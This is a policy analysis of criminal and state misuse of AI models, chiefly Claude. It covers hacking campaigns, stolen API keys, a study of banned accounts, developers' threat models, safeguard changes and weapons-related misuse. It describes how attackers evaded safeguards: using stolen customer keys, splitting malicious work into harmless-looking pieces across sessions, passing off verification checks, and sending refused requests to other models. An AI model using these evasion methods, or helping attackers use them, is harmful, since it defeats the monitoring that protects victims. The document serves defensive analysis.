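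The actor got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three. The Chinese state group behind GTG-1002 had breached about 13 percent of its targets. The difference is probably due more to the targets' defences than to the attackers, since a small political organisation's website is usually easier to break into than a large technology company.

At least four of the victims' websites had a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Claude helped the lone hacktivist develop and debug an attack that used the flaw against these party websites, all in one session. The flaw may have belonged to a known type, since Anthropic reports no entirely new techniques, but unknown flaws in widely used software are the concern behind the hardest-step assumption.

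Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but gives little evidence of what this hacktivist could do without Claude. Someone who can plan a tool for finding and rotating keys may already be a competent programmer, in which case Claude mainly saved time.

The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The stolen student applications included data from minors. The hacktivist copied about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, and some of those records listed people's political opinions.

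The hacktivist then combined the stolen material with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers, and built a search engine for them. Anyone could use it on anonymous websites to search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. The people listed risk harassment or violence, so money is a poor measure of the harm. Anthropic cannot reverse the harm by closing an account, because the search engine runs without Claude.

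### What banning a stolen account achieves

The assumption that attackers use their own accounts was partly right even in these cases. GTG-50020 had its own keys before it stole any, and Anthropic banned accounts associated with the ShinyHunters affiliates. Banned attackers have to open new accounts, which takes some time and may expose them again.

When an attacker uses a stolen account, tracing it leads to an honest company, and banning that company would punish it for being robbed. The developer can instead cancel just the stolen key, but this also interrupts any legitimate product that uses the key until the owner installs a new one. The attacker may also have other stolen keys ready.

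How much cancelling stolen keys slows an attacker depends on how quickly the developer or the owner finds each one. An attacker who uses one key at a time needs about 17 a year if each lasts three weeks, as METR's did, and 365 if each lasts a day. A program that constantly searches public software might find that many. Cancelling keys quickly is therefore effective against a thief who found one by chance, but much less so against someone like GTG-50029.

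Identity checks do not stop an attacker who has a stolen key, and GTG-50020 had also found ways past the checks on new accounts. It automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and it set up fake verification pages that passed a victim's details to the real service. When the victim completed the real identity check, the attacker took over the verified session. Anthropic does not report that GTG-50020 opened Claude accounts this way, but an AI developer's identity check could have the same weakness.

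### Detection, warnings and limits

Developers can still recognise an attacker by what the requests do, whoever owns the account. In an invented example, each customer normally sends 10,000 requests a day, and an attacker needs to send another 5,000. If the attacker uses one stolen key, that customer's traffic rises by 50 percent, which a simple alarm would catch. If the attacker spreads the requests over 50 stolen keys, each customer's traffic rises by only 1 percent, and no customer is likely to notice. But the developer may be able to see that 50 unrelated customers are suddenly examining the same political party's website.

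Anthropic reconstructed a month of attacks by the hacktivist GTG-50029, even though the attacker had used only stolen keys. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic can follow an attacker across customers' accounts. It doesn't show that Anthropic can do so quickly, because GTG-50029 had already broken into 14 organisations.

In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic said it had updated its classifiers and widened its detection of high-risk behaviour. Because the study covered only banned accounts, it probably included few attackers using somebody else's account. Anthropic has not published how often the improved detection catches stolen keys or wrongly flags honest customers.

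Warnings worked well at METR. In March, when nobody warned it, the attacker used its key for three weeks. In May, soon after the tip, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A warning also lets the owner look for the leak. If the owner cancels a key without finding out how the thief got it, the thief may steal the next one too, as would have happened to the victims of the fake Claude Code programs.

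Customers can also limit the damage by capping the spending on each key. The Mexican firm lost about $1,700 an hour on average, so a limit of $1,800, ten times its normal monthly bill, would have cut the thief off after just over an hour at that rate. Such a limit is less practical for an organisation whose use varies as much as METR's, and at the time METR had no way to set one on the key it lost. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

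Limits on access to the strongest models had the clearest success, because GTG-50020 wanted an unreleased model and never got one. METR also limited access internally. The researcher who lost the key in March had no access to sensitive models, so the thief could use only publicly available ones.

Anthropic credits the safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models with making them much less useful for attacks. The absence of those models from these cases is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it seems, since Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects. The report includes one case in which somebody copied the outputs of a Fable or Mythos-class model to train a rival, so the safeguards did not stop everyone who broke the rules. They also made little difference to the airline, the software providers and the political parties, because their attackers had managed with Anthropic's less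 capable models.

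## How typical these campaigns are of AI misuse

Developers and security companies mostly publish the cases they find striking, so the campaigns described so far are a poor sample of how criminals use AI. The best public data on ordinary misuse come from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users were much less ambitious than the attackers behind GTG-2002 and GTG-1002.

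### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and left out those with too little detail about what the user was doing. It summarised each remaining account's activity and matched the actions in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (aims such as avoiding detection) and techniques (particular ways of achieving those aims). This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

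Anthropic then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts.

| Part | Points | What Anthropic grades |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed, what other intelligence suggested, and how the user avoided detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface was, with coding agents and direct software access scoring highest |
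| Impact | 0 to 30 | The actual or potential consequences |

Claude itself grades the user's skill, based on the user's requests and use of tools. Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators grade the impact.

Risk analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that one missing part does not hide the others. Suppose a user with obvious criminal intent builds working malware and gets 30 points for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but none for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives zero, while adding gives 60. Addition makes sense for a company that wants to notice such users before they attack anyone, but the score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

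### What most of the accounts did

Most of the users were preparing attacks or writing tools.

| What users had Claude help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other attack capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The intrusions in which Claude moved through a victim's network therefore resemble only a small minority of these accounts. The risk scores also suggest that such cases are rare. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* analyses 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same data, and at most seven of them (fewer than 1 percent) were in the two highest of Anthropic's four risk tiers.

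Even the figure for lateral movement is hard to interpret because, according to Verizon, Anthropic counted a technique both when Claude only wrote code for it and when an agent carried it out. Someone who asked for a program that could spread through a network might therefore be counted, even if the program never ran. The percentages don't show how often Claude carried out the techniques itself.

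Anthropic's figures could also be too low. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so if an attacker wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the network by hand or with another company's model, it would miss the second step. The FortiGate attacker divided the work between two AI services.

It is also unclear whether each account represents a separate attacker. GTG-1002 used many accounts, but the study uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably and does not explain whether Anthropic merged accounts that belonged to one group. If Anthropic did not, the study overstates the number of attackers and may understate how much each of them did.

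A small minority of accounts can still cause most of the harm, so the typical case may not be the one that matters most. If each of the 54 accounts used for lateral movement did 20 times as much damage as each of the other 778, the 54 would cause 58 percent of the total. The factor of 20 is invented, because nobody has published figures for damage by account.

The study also covers only cyber attacks, so it leaves out most of what the North Korean workers and the dating-app studio did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, has eight case studies. Four concern covert influence operations, three concern scams, and none is listed as a break-in. The scams include romance scams and, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), fake legal services. OpenAI chose these cases, so their mix doesn't show how common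 each kind of misuse is, but they do show that a study of hacking accounts cannot represent AI misuse as a whole.

### What a count of techniques misses

The number of techniques an account used did not reliably indicate its risk, although security teams have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker. GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

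A count of techniques treats each one separately. One user might ask Claude for 30 unrelated scripts over several months and never run most of them. Another might have an agent use 30 techniques against a single network, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Both would have a count of 30, but the second is far more dangerous.

ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, in which a model links the stages of an attack, adapts when a step fails and continues without a person. Its entries mostly describe attackers' actions, such as copying passwords or logging in to another machine. A login leaves much the same trace whether a person or a model chose to make it, so defenders who compiled techniques from past intrusions had little reason to record who made the decision.

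Anthropic wants MITRE to add categories for autonomous behaviour, and the two are discussing it. AI developers could use such categories most easily because they can see the instructions given to the model. A victim would usually have to infer autonomy from the speed and pattern of the activity.

Anthropic attributes GTG-1002's high score to how the group had its agent chain techniques together. This orchestration may be why the group was dangerous, but the published scoring method does not establish that it explains the score, because none of the method's three parts explicitly measures it. A skilled state group with clear intent, hidden connections and confirmed victims would have scored highly anyway. Anthropic would have to publish the group's points for each part to show how much the orchestration contributed.

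### How much the users' skill mattered

Anthropic found a correlation of only 0.28 between users' technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which means that differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. Leaving skill out of the score hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, and the six highest stayed in the same order. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that Claude helped the least skilled users with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20.

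Anthropic takes this as a sign that an attacker's skill is a poor predictor of how much uplift they get from a model. If so, it would be good evidence against the skill assumption, but the study did not compare what people could do with and without Claude. The rest of the score combines factors such as intent, interface and potential harm, and a novice can have worse intentions than an expert without being better at hacking.

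The skill grades may also be wrong because, as with the North Korean workers, people's requests don't reliably show their ability. Random errors in the grades weaken a correlation even when true skill matters a great deal. The number of techniques has a similar problem, because an experienced attacker who already has a password-stealing program doesn't need to ask Claude for one.

Oddly, Anthropic also reports that people who used only chat, only direct software access or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, even though its risk score gives more points for coding agents and direct access than for chat. Either those extra points are few, or chat users scored higher on other factors, perhaps because Anthropic only notices and documents chat users whose requests are especially alarming. The comparison is also fairly weak because 80 percent of the accounts had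 misused Claude Code.

The study shows that Anthropic can't safely ignore an account just because its user seems unskilled, though it doesn't show that unskilled users achieve as much as experts.

### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Nearly all of these accounts were rated medium. At most 46 of the 832 accounts, or 5.5 percent, were in the two highest tiers, even assuming that Anthropic put all 39 accounts it added after Verizon's analysis there. The rise therefore mainly reflects fewer low-risk accounts and more medium-risk ones, rather than many more attackers like GTG-1002.

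Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The figures below are invented to show how better detection could account for the entire rise.

| Invented figures | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk users on the platform | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk users on the platform | 500 | 500 |
| Lower-risk users who end up in the study | 20% | 20% |
| Higher-risk users who end up in the study | 20% | 50% |
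| Higher-risk share of the study | 33% | 56% |

In this example, the users did not change, but Anthropic became better at finding the more dangerous ones, or at documenting them well enough to include them. To explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become two and a half times as good at this, relative to its detection of other users, within about six months. That is a large improvement, so better detection seems more likely to explain part of the rise than all of it.

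Between the two halves, Claude's use for account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist in a compromised system) rose by 8.9 percent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in what users asked for, towards work inside victims' networks. The shift is modest, though, and the same study describes the most common techniques and their frequency as largely stable. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

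Anthropic's case would be stronger if it had reported the result for accounts caught by one detection method that stayed the same all year. The move towards using Claude inside networks is plausible, partly because it fits the later campaigns, but it is probably smaller than the jump from 33 to 56 percent suggests.

### Old methods used faster

Verizon usually studies attacks from the victims' side. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries, using incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and data from almost a hundred contributors. But its analysis of attackers' use of AI relied on accounts that Anthropic had banned and on Anthropic's classification of them, so that analysis is a second look at the same evidence rather than independent confirmation.

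Verizon examined whether attackers were using AI for rare or common techniques. For each technique that a user had worked on with Claude, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median count was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". It suggested that defenders should work faster but did not yet need to reinvent their methods. Insurance Journal (2026) also quoted Verizon's warning that this assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

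The test can identify rare techniques in the catalogue but not behaviour that the catalogue omits, as Verizon itself points out. An attack like GTG-1002 could look ordinary by this measure, because every step might be common even if nobody had previously let a model link so many together. The finding is good evidence that AI-assisted attackers mostly use old techniques, but it doesn't show whether they combine those techniques in new ways.

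Verizon also compared what attackers asked Claude for with how breaches began. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but only 16 percent of breaches started with phishing, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful. That is reasonable, but better filters could have offset more convincing messages, and Verizon's data do not cover fraud against individuals, where AI may help more.

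Exploiting software flaws is a more worrying case. It made up 32 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and the share of breaches that began this way rose from 20 to 31 percent in a year. AI may have contributed to the rise, but organisations falling behind on repairs could also explain it. They fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 percent, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11.

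*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press release for the report, gave AI a larger role. Verizon wrote that attackers were using AI to cut the time needed to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The release also notes that the data are from 2025 and predate the latest models. Verizon's breach figures therefore can't show how much difference the continuously running agents and stolen AI accounts of 2026 have made.

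Ransom payments, a rough measure, show no sign that many extortionists used models to set better demands, as the GTG-2002 attacker tried to do. The median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, and 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay. Widespread use might have raised payments, but too few criminals may have been using models this way by October 2025 to affect the median.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes attackers and scammers among its users as fitting AI into their existing work rather than designing new workflows around it. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use AI to work more efficiently and make fewer mistakes. The groups behind GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 are exceptions, because both designed systems that depended on a model.

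OpenAI also found more people using models from several companies. A likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. When users split their work this way, each developer sees only part of it.

### Larger figures from security companies

Some companies report much steeper growth. According to News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 percent in 2025. The phrase describes the attackers, so if a group counts as AI-enabled because it translates its emails with a chatbot, the increase may include many attacks in which AI played no important part.

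IBM (2026) reported that AI-driven attacks had increased by 56 percent and added an average of $1 million to the cost of a breach. Victims can seldom tell whether an attacker used AI, so both figures depend heavily on how IBM identified such attacks. Something other than AI may also explain the extra cost, since well-organised attackers may be more likely both to use AI and to choose rich victims. IBM studied 602 organisations and, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, included no breach of more than 115,380 records, so the Odido theft, which had millions of victims, would have been far too large to include.

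Both companies also sell security services, so they benefit when customers worry about AI attacks. That is not a reason to dismiss their figures, but neither figure is good evidence of how much of the growth AI caused.

### Can outsiders check the developers' reports?

Security researchers complained that they could not verify Anthropic's claims about GTG-1002, and the study of banned accounts has a similar problem. Anthropic published a map of the techniques and a description of its scoring method, but the study omits the account summaries and the points given for each part of the score. Readers can't test whether another analyst would have graded the same user as skilled, or whether a small change in the points would have moved many accounts from low risk to medium.

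Attackers' exaggerations are a further problem. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to influence operations from Russia and Iran. The Russian operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their achievements. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI could not corroborate all of these claims. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

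Conversations with a model are good evidence of what a user asked for, but weaker evidence of what the user did. Hackers' claims to Claude about how much they have stolen also need checking. A developer that repeated such claims unverified could exaggerate a campaign even if it reported its own records accurately.

Outsiders could check some of the Russian operators' claims. The operators wrote that they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that a Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to the story. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names, and anyone can read those that remain online. But readers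 have to rely on OpenAI for the claim that the operations used ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

Influence operations are easier for outsiders to confirm because they have to reach the public. The evidence of a break-in usually stays with the victim, who often has legal or commercial reasons to keep it private. The hacking campaigns with the best outside evidence are those where someone else had their own records. For example, Gambit recovered the attacker's conversations in the Mexican case, and Microsoft observed the hotel attacks. METR described an attack on itself.

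Outside evidence also tends to show more clearly that an attack happened than how much of it a model carried out. Developers could help outsiders assess the model's role without publishing dangerous details or identifying victims. For example, Anthropic could let independent analysts grade a random sample of its banned accounts under a confidentiality agreement, without seeing the original scores. If the sample included accounts that Anthropic had left out for lack of detail, the analysts could also estimate how much leaving them out had changed the results.

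## Which assumptions failed and what developers changed

The table compares twelve campaigns with the five assumptions. "Contradicted" means the published facts clearly conflict with an assumption. "Partly" means that they conflict with part of it, or that the evidence is doubtful. "Untouched" means that the campaign fits the assumption, or that there is too little published evidence to tell.

The last column gives the main mismatch with developers' published threat models. "Absent" means nobody had described the pathway, "below the floor" means it was too small to track, and "misplaced" means it was expected from another actor or a stronger model, or at a later date.

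| Campaign | Skill | Adviser | Hardest-step | Visible-intent | Own-account | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | partly | partly | contradicted | partly | untouched | below the floor |
| Ransomware seller (GTG-5004) | partly | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | below the floor |
| North Korean workers | partly | untouched | contradicted | contradicted | partly | absent |
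| Chinese espionage (GTG-1002) | untouched | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted | untouched | misplaced |
| Mexican government breach | partly | partly | contradicted | partly | untouched | below the floor |
| FortiGate break-ins | partly | untouched | contradicted | untouched | untouched | below the floor |
| Dating-app studio (GTG-15001) | untouched | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted | untouched | below the floor |
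| Malware-rebuilding spies (GTG-20006) | untouched | contradicted | contradicted | untouched | untouched | absent |
| Continuous flaw research (GTG-10007) | partly | partly | partly | untouched | untouched | misplaced |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | partly | contradicted | contradicted | untouched | partly | below the floor |
| Attacks on AI companies (GTG-50020) | untouched | partly | contradicted | untouched | partly | absent |
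| Hacktivist (GTG-50029) | untouched | partly | partly | untouched | contradicted | absent |

Nine of the twelve campaigns contradict the hardest-step assumption, more than contradict any other assumption. The two partial cases are those where attackers used a model to find or exploit previously unknown flaws. None of the nine caused harm close to the severe-harm floor. They are good evidence that a model can help people do real damage long before it can break into hardened systems, but not that such a model can help cause a catastrophe. A developer could reply that its framework was only ever meant to address catastrophes.

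No campaign clearly contradicts the skill assumption, although Anthropic's boldest claims are about that assumption. Anthropic's September 2026 report has the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but one of the three examples under it is a state espionage operator, which is a sophisticated attacker. In the seven partial cases, nobody knows what the attackers could have done without a model.

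The cases differ most on the adviser assumption, and better models don't fully explain the difference. In September 2025, GTG-1002 had Claude working for hours between human decisions, but several months later the attacker in Mexico was still writing roughly one prompt for every five commands. The software that attackers build around a model seems to matter at least as much as when the attack took place.

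Many of the "untouched" cells for visible intent reflect missing information, because Anthropic seldom explains how attackers got harmful requests past its safeguards. The assumption that attackers use their own accounts held in eight campaigns, as far as anyone has reported. In three of the other four, attackers used AI keys stolen from honest customers.

Eight of the twelve rows rely almost entirely on Anthropic's own account, and the twelve campaigns are not a random sample, so the counts don't reliably show how often each assumption fails in AI-assisted crime generally.

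### Did developers expect the wrong attackers?

Anthropic's threat intelligence team comes closest to arguing that the threat models had the wrong actors and routes. It wrote in the same report that many commentators focus on AI developing exploits at scale, but that the risk is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", the full sequence of steps in an attack. The team did not mention Anthropic's own policy, which in May 2025 listed chains of zero-day exploits first among its examples.

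The best statistical evidence for this view comes from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, which found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that had used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Copying stored passwords in bulk and hiding control programs on web servers were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. These are familiar steps attackers take once inside a network. OpenAI included lateral movement in its Medium level in 2023 but removed that level in 2025.

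However, the finding is partly circular. Guru and colleagues write that these activities "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring", so accounts that engaged in them were bound to score well above average.

Defenders of the frameworks can also point out that developers described many of these routes. OpenAI wrote in 2023 about low-level attackers who rely on phishing and purchased tools, and Google wrote in 2024 about cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations. For six of the campaigns in the table, the developers had a reasonable idea of what might happen but decided not to track it.

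That reply does not work for the four campaigns marked "absent". The omission of stolen customer accounts is especially hard to excuse, because Anthropic was already planning against the theft of its models but published nothing similar about the theft of its customers' access.

### Catastrophes and ordinary crime

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of a narrow framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has focused on catastrophes from the start. The first version set out the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

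In an appendix, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company gives extra attention to a few risks. Anthropic expects to develop more robust safeguards this way than by "spreading ourselves thin" over many risks, and thinks that some of the safeguards will be useful elsewhere. It leaves the monitoring of AI-assisted cyber attacks to its threat intelligence work. It judges a possible threat mainly by four things:

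- how much damage it could do, and how likely that is
- whether AI clearly adds to the risk
- whether the scenario is plausible given the history of similar attacks
- other considerations, such as whether the work would help with other threats and whether the company would get early warning

Cyber attacks meet some of these criteria fairly well. The campaigns are evidence that AI adds to the risk, at least by saving attackers labour. Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Serious biological attacks have been much rarer than serious cyber attacks, so Anthropic has to rely on this exception to put biology first.

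Anthropic's choice to treat cyber and biological risks differently is easier to defend on the grounds of early warning. Criminals break into companies all the time, so a developer can learn from small cyber attacks before a large one happens. The first biological catastrophe might come without smaller attacks before it, so prevention matters more there. This is a strong argument, provided that the developer acts on the warnings it gets from cyber attacks.

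The criterion about damage depends on how one adds up small harms. Anthropic describes expected damage as the sum, over all potential harms, of each harm's probability times its size. To use invented figures, a trillion-dollar catastrophe with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected damage of $1 billion a year, the same as 2,000 extortion attacks that each cost $500,000. But a society can recover from 2,000 extortion attacks and may not recover from a catastrophe, so it is reasonable to give the catastrophe more weight than its expected damage alone would give it.

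Anthropic writes that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and otherwise reasons informally. It publicly applies the criteria only to the four threats it selected, so readers can see why those threats are in the framework but not how close cyber attacks came to being included.

The other reply to Anthropic is that enforcing a usage policy can come too late. Anthropic banned the users in all of its own cases, but often only after they had broken into several organisations. When a threat has its own capability threshold, developers add safeguards before the misuse begins, and one biology case from 2026 suggests that this helps.

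In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a region it does not serve had spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Anthropic's biological safeguards block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical. It does not claim that the researcher meant any harm, but the safeguards would have restricted a malicious user in the same way. The attacker behind GTG-2002, by contrast, could use an ordinary coding agent to scan networks and sort stolen files.

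These safeguards also have limits. Anthropic found another platform, used by dozens of life scientists, that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. A threshold at one company protects the public much less if a capable model elsewhere lacks comparable safeguards.

### Was it mainly a matter of timing?

Anthropic has also blamed timing, saying in November 2025 that it had predicted the abilities used in GTG-1002 but that the speed of the change stood out. Ten months later it wrote that GTG-1002's method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download programs that reproduce much of the software GTG-1002 had to build. If that is right, a method that took a well-resourced state group considerable work became widely available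 in less than a year.

Anthropic investigated a limited number of groups and published the most striking ones, so "every class of actors" is a narrower claim than it sounds. The public software is better evidence of fast change because other people can examine it.

The timing explanation works well for GTG-1002 and GTG-10007, the two campaigns the table marks as misplaced. It can't explain the case of the North Korean workers, because no developer had included their use of AI in a threat model for any year.

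The companies' later actions help show whether they were wrong only about timing. A developer that was wrong only about timing could keep its thresholds and expect models to cross them sooner. OpenAI's actions fit this fairly well. In April 2025 it wrote that its models could not yet pose severe cyber risks. It first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, and it designated one as Critical that September. OpenAI had defined both levels in advance by what a model can do, so real misuse could count towards a designation only as evidence of capability.

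Google, by contrast, dropped its threshold for cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations in September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic disclosed GTG-2002. That was probably too soon for the case to have influenced the revision. Google gave no reason for the change, citing neither misuse nor capability.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic had more time to respond. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, six months after the company disclosed GTG-2002 and three months after it disclosed GTG-1002. The policy sets four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could do far more damage. The third covers sabotage by AI models, and the fourth covers models that could automate or greatly speed up research in important fields.

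None of the four covers cyber attacks by users. In May 2025, Anthropic had at least listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability that needed investigation. The closest thing now is part of the sabotage threat, where Anthropic worries that a model with wide access inside a company or government might plant software flaws and exploit them. In that scenario the model is the attacker, whereas people chose the targets in the hacking campaigns.

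Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which one careful developer pauses while less careful ones carry on and set the pace, rather than to misuse or new capabilities. It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI, the earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

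The new policy does make it easier to dispute which threats Anthropic leaves out. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and state how it chose the threats. An outsider who thinks cyber attacks belong on the list can now respond to written criteria, which the earlier policy did not provide in this form.

Several smaller revisions followed, which Anthropic (2026) lists publicly with a short explanation of each. In April it clarified the threshold for automated AI research and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, more power over outside reviews. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None of the 2026 entries up to the May revision mentions cyber misuse. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

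### Blocking requests and verifying defenders

Real misuse had a clearer influence on Anthropic's everyday safeguards than on its framework. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that their findings about banned accounts had shaped how the company detects and disrupts attacks. One measure they listed was a system on Anthropic's most capable models that blocks prohibited cyber requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or copy large amounts of data out of a network.

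Another measure was the Cyber Verification Program, which covers work that both attackers and defenders do. For example, a security tester looking for a way into a client's network may ask exactly the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic now handles the riskier requests of this kind through the program, which lets defenders continue their work.

Model capability also influenced what Anthropic changed. The company put the blocking system on its most capable models, and the same list includes Project Glasswing, in which it studies the offensive abilities of its strongest model before releasing it widely. Anthropic has not published enough to show which measures it would have introduced without the banned accounts.

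Blocking individual requests works best against people like GTG-5004, who need the model to write something plainly malicious. It might also have stopped the largest thefts of data. It does little to stop attackers who divide their work into harmless-looking pieces, and nothing to stop a North Korean worker who asks for help with a web page. Guru and colleagues seem aware of this, since they are also developing ways to detect patterns over many steps, such as an agent that moves through a network and decides for itself where to go next.

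Verification has a different weakness, which is that it works only if the person using a verified account is the person Anthropic checked. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and "trusted access programs". A verified account is more valuable to steal because it can do things that ordinary accounts cannot. Verification is still better than giving everyone the same access, but Anthropic has to watch verified accounts at least as closely as the rest.

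### Conventional weapons, a category that came from real cases

Anthropic's usage policy already banned help with designing weapons, but none of the company's four thresholds was about conventional weapons such as rockets and armed drones. Version 3.0 does list "weapons development" as an example under automated research. To reach that threshold, a model would have to do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and for now Anthropic tests this only for AI research. Helping a small group with one part of a weapon falls far short of that threshold.

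Anthropic describes one such group, GTG-87001, as an engineering cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The cell used Claude Code in place of human programmers to develop guidance software. It ran several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

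The cell hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

The September 2026 report describes five other weapons cases, three in China and two in Russia. In the four cases that involved developing weapons, including the one in Yemen, the users already knew the hardware well. Claude seems to have done the work of programmers they lacked rather than turned amateurs into weapons engineers. But the potential harm is greater than in most of the hacking cases, because a working guided missile can kill many people.

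### Tests that followed the misuse

On 10 September 2026, the same day as that report, Anthropic also published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*. The team that tests its models for dangerous abilities had developed two groups of evaluations. One measures how well models can identify and locate people, and the other how well they can write control software for small drones in a simulator.

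In one of the locating tests, models had to work out where 6,000 photographs came from without any search tools. In another, they could search the web and had to find the homes of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users from one week of posts. In the hardest drone test, a model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle in nine settings, ranging from a brightly coloured parked car to a camouflaged one. Each model had 540 launches in total. The table includes Kimi K3, an open-weights model, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately.

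| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in locating a photograph | 181 km | 37 km | 47 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Median error in locating a user's home | 21.7 km | 20.1 km | 20.9 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Simulated drone launches that hit the vehicle | 20% | 13% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

For a rough comparison, the best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 kilometres, but they see different pictures and can move around in them. The medians for the Twitter users can mislead. At least one model reliably placed 8 percent of the users within a kilometre of home, and Anthropic thinks that about a sixth of those were mostly lucky guesses.

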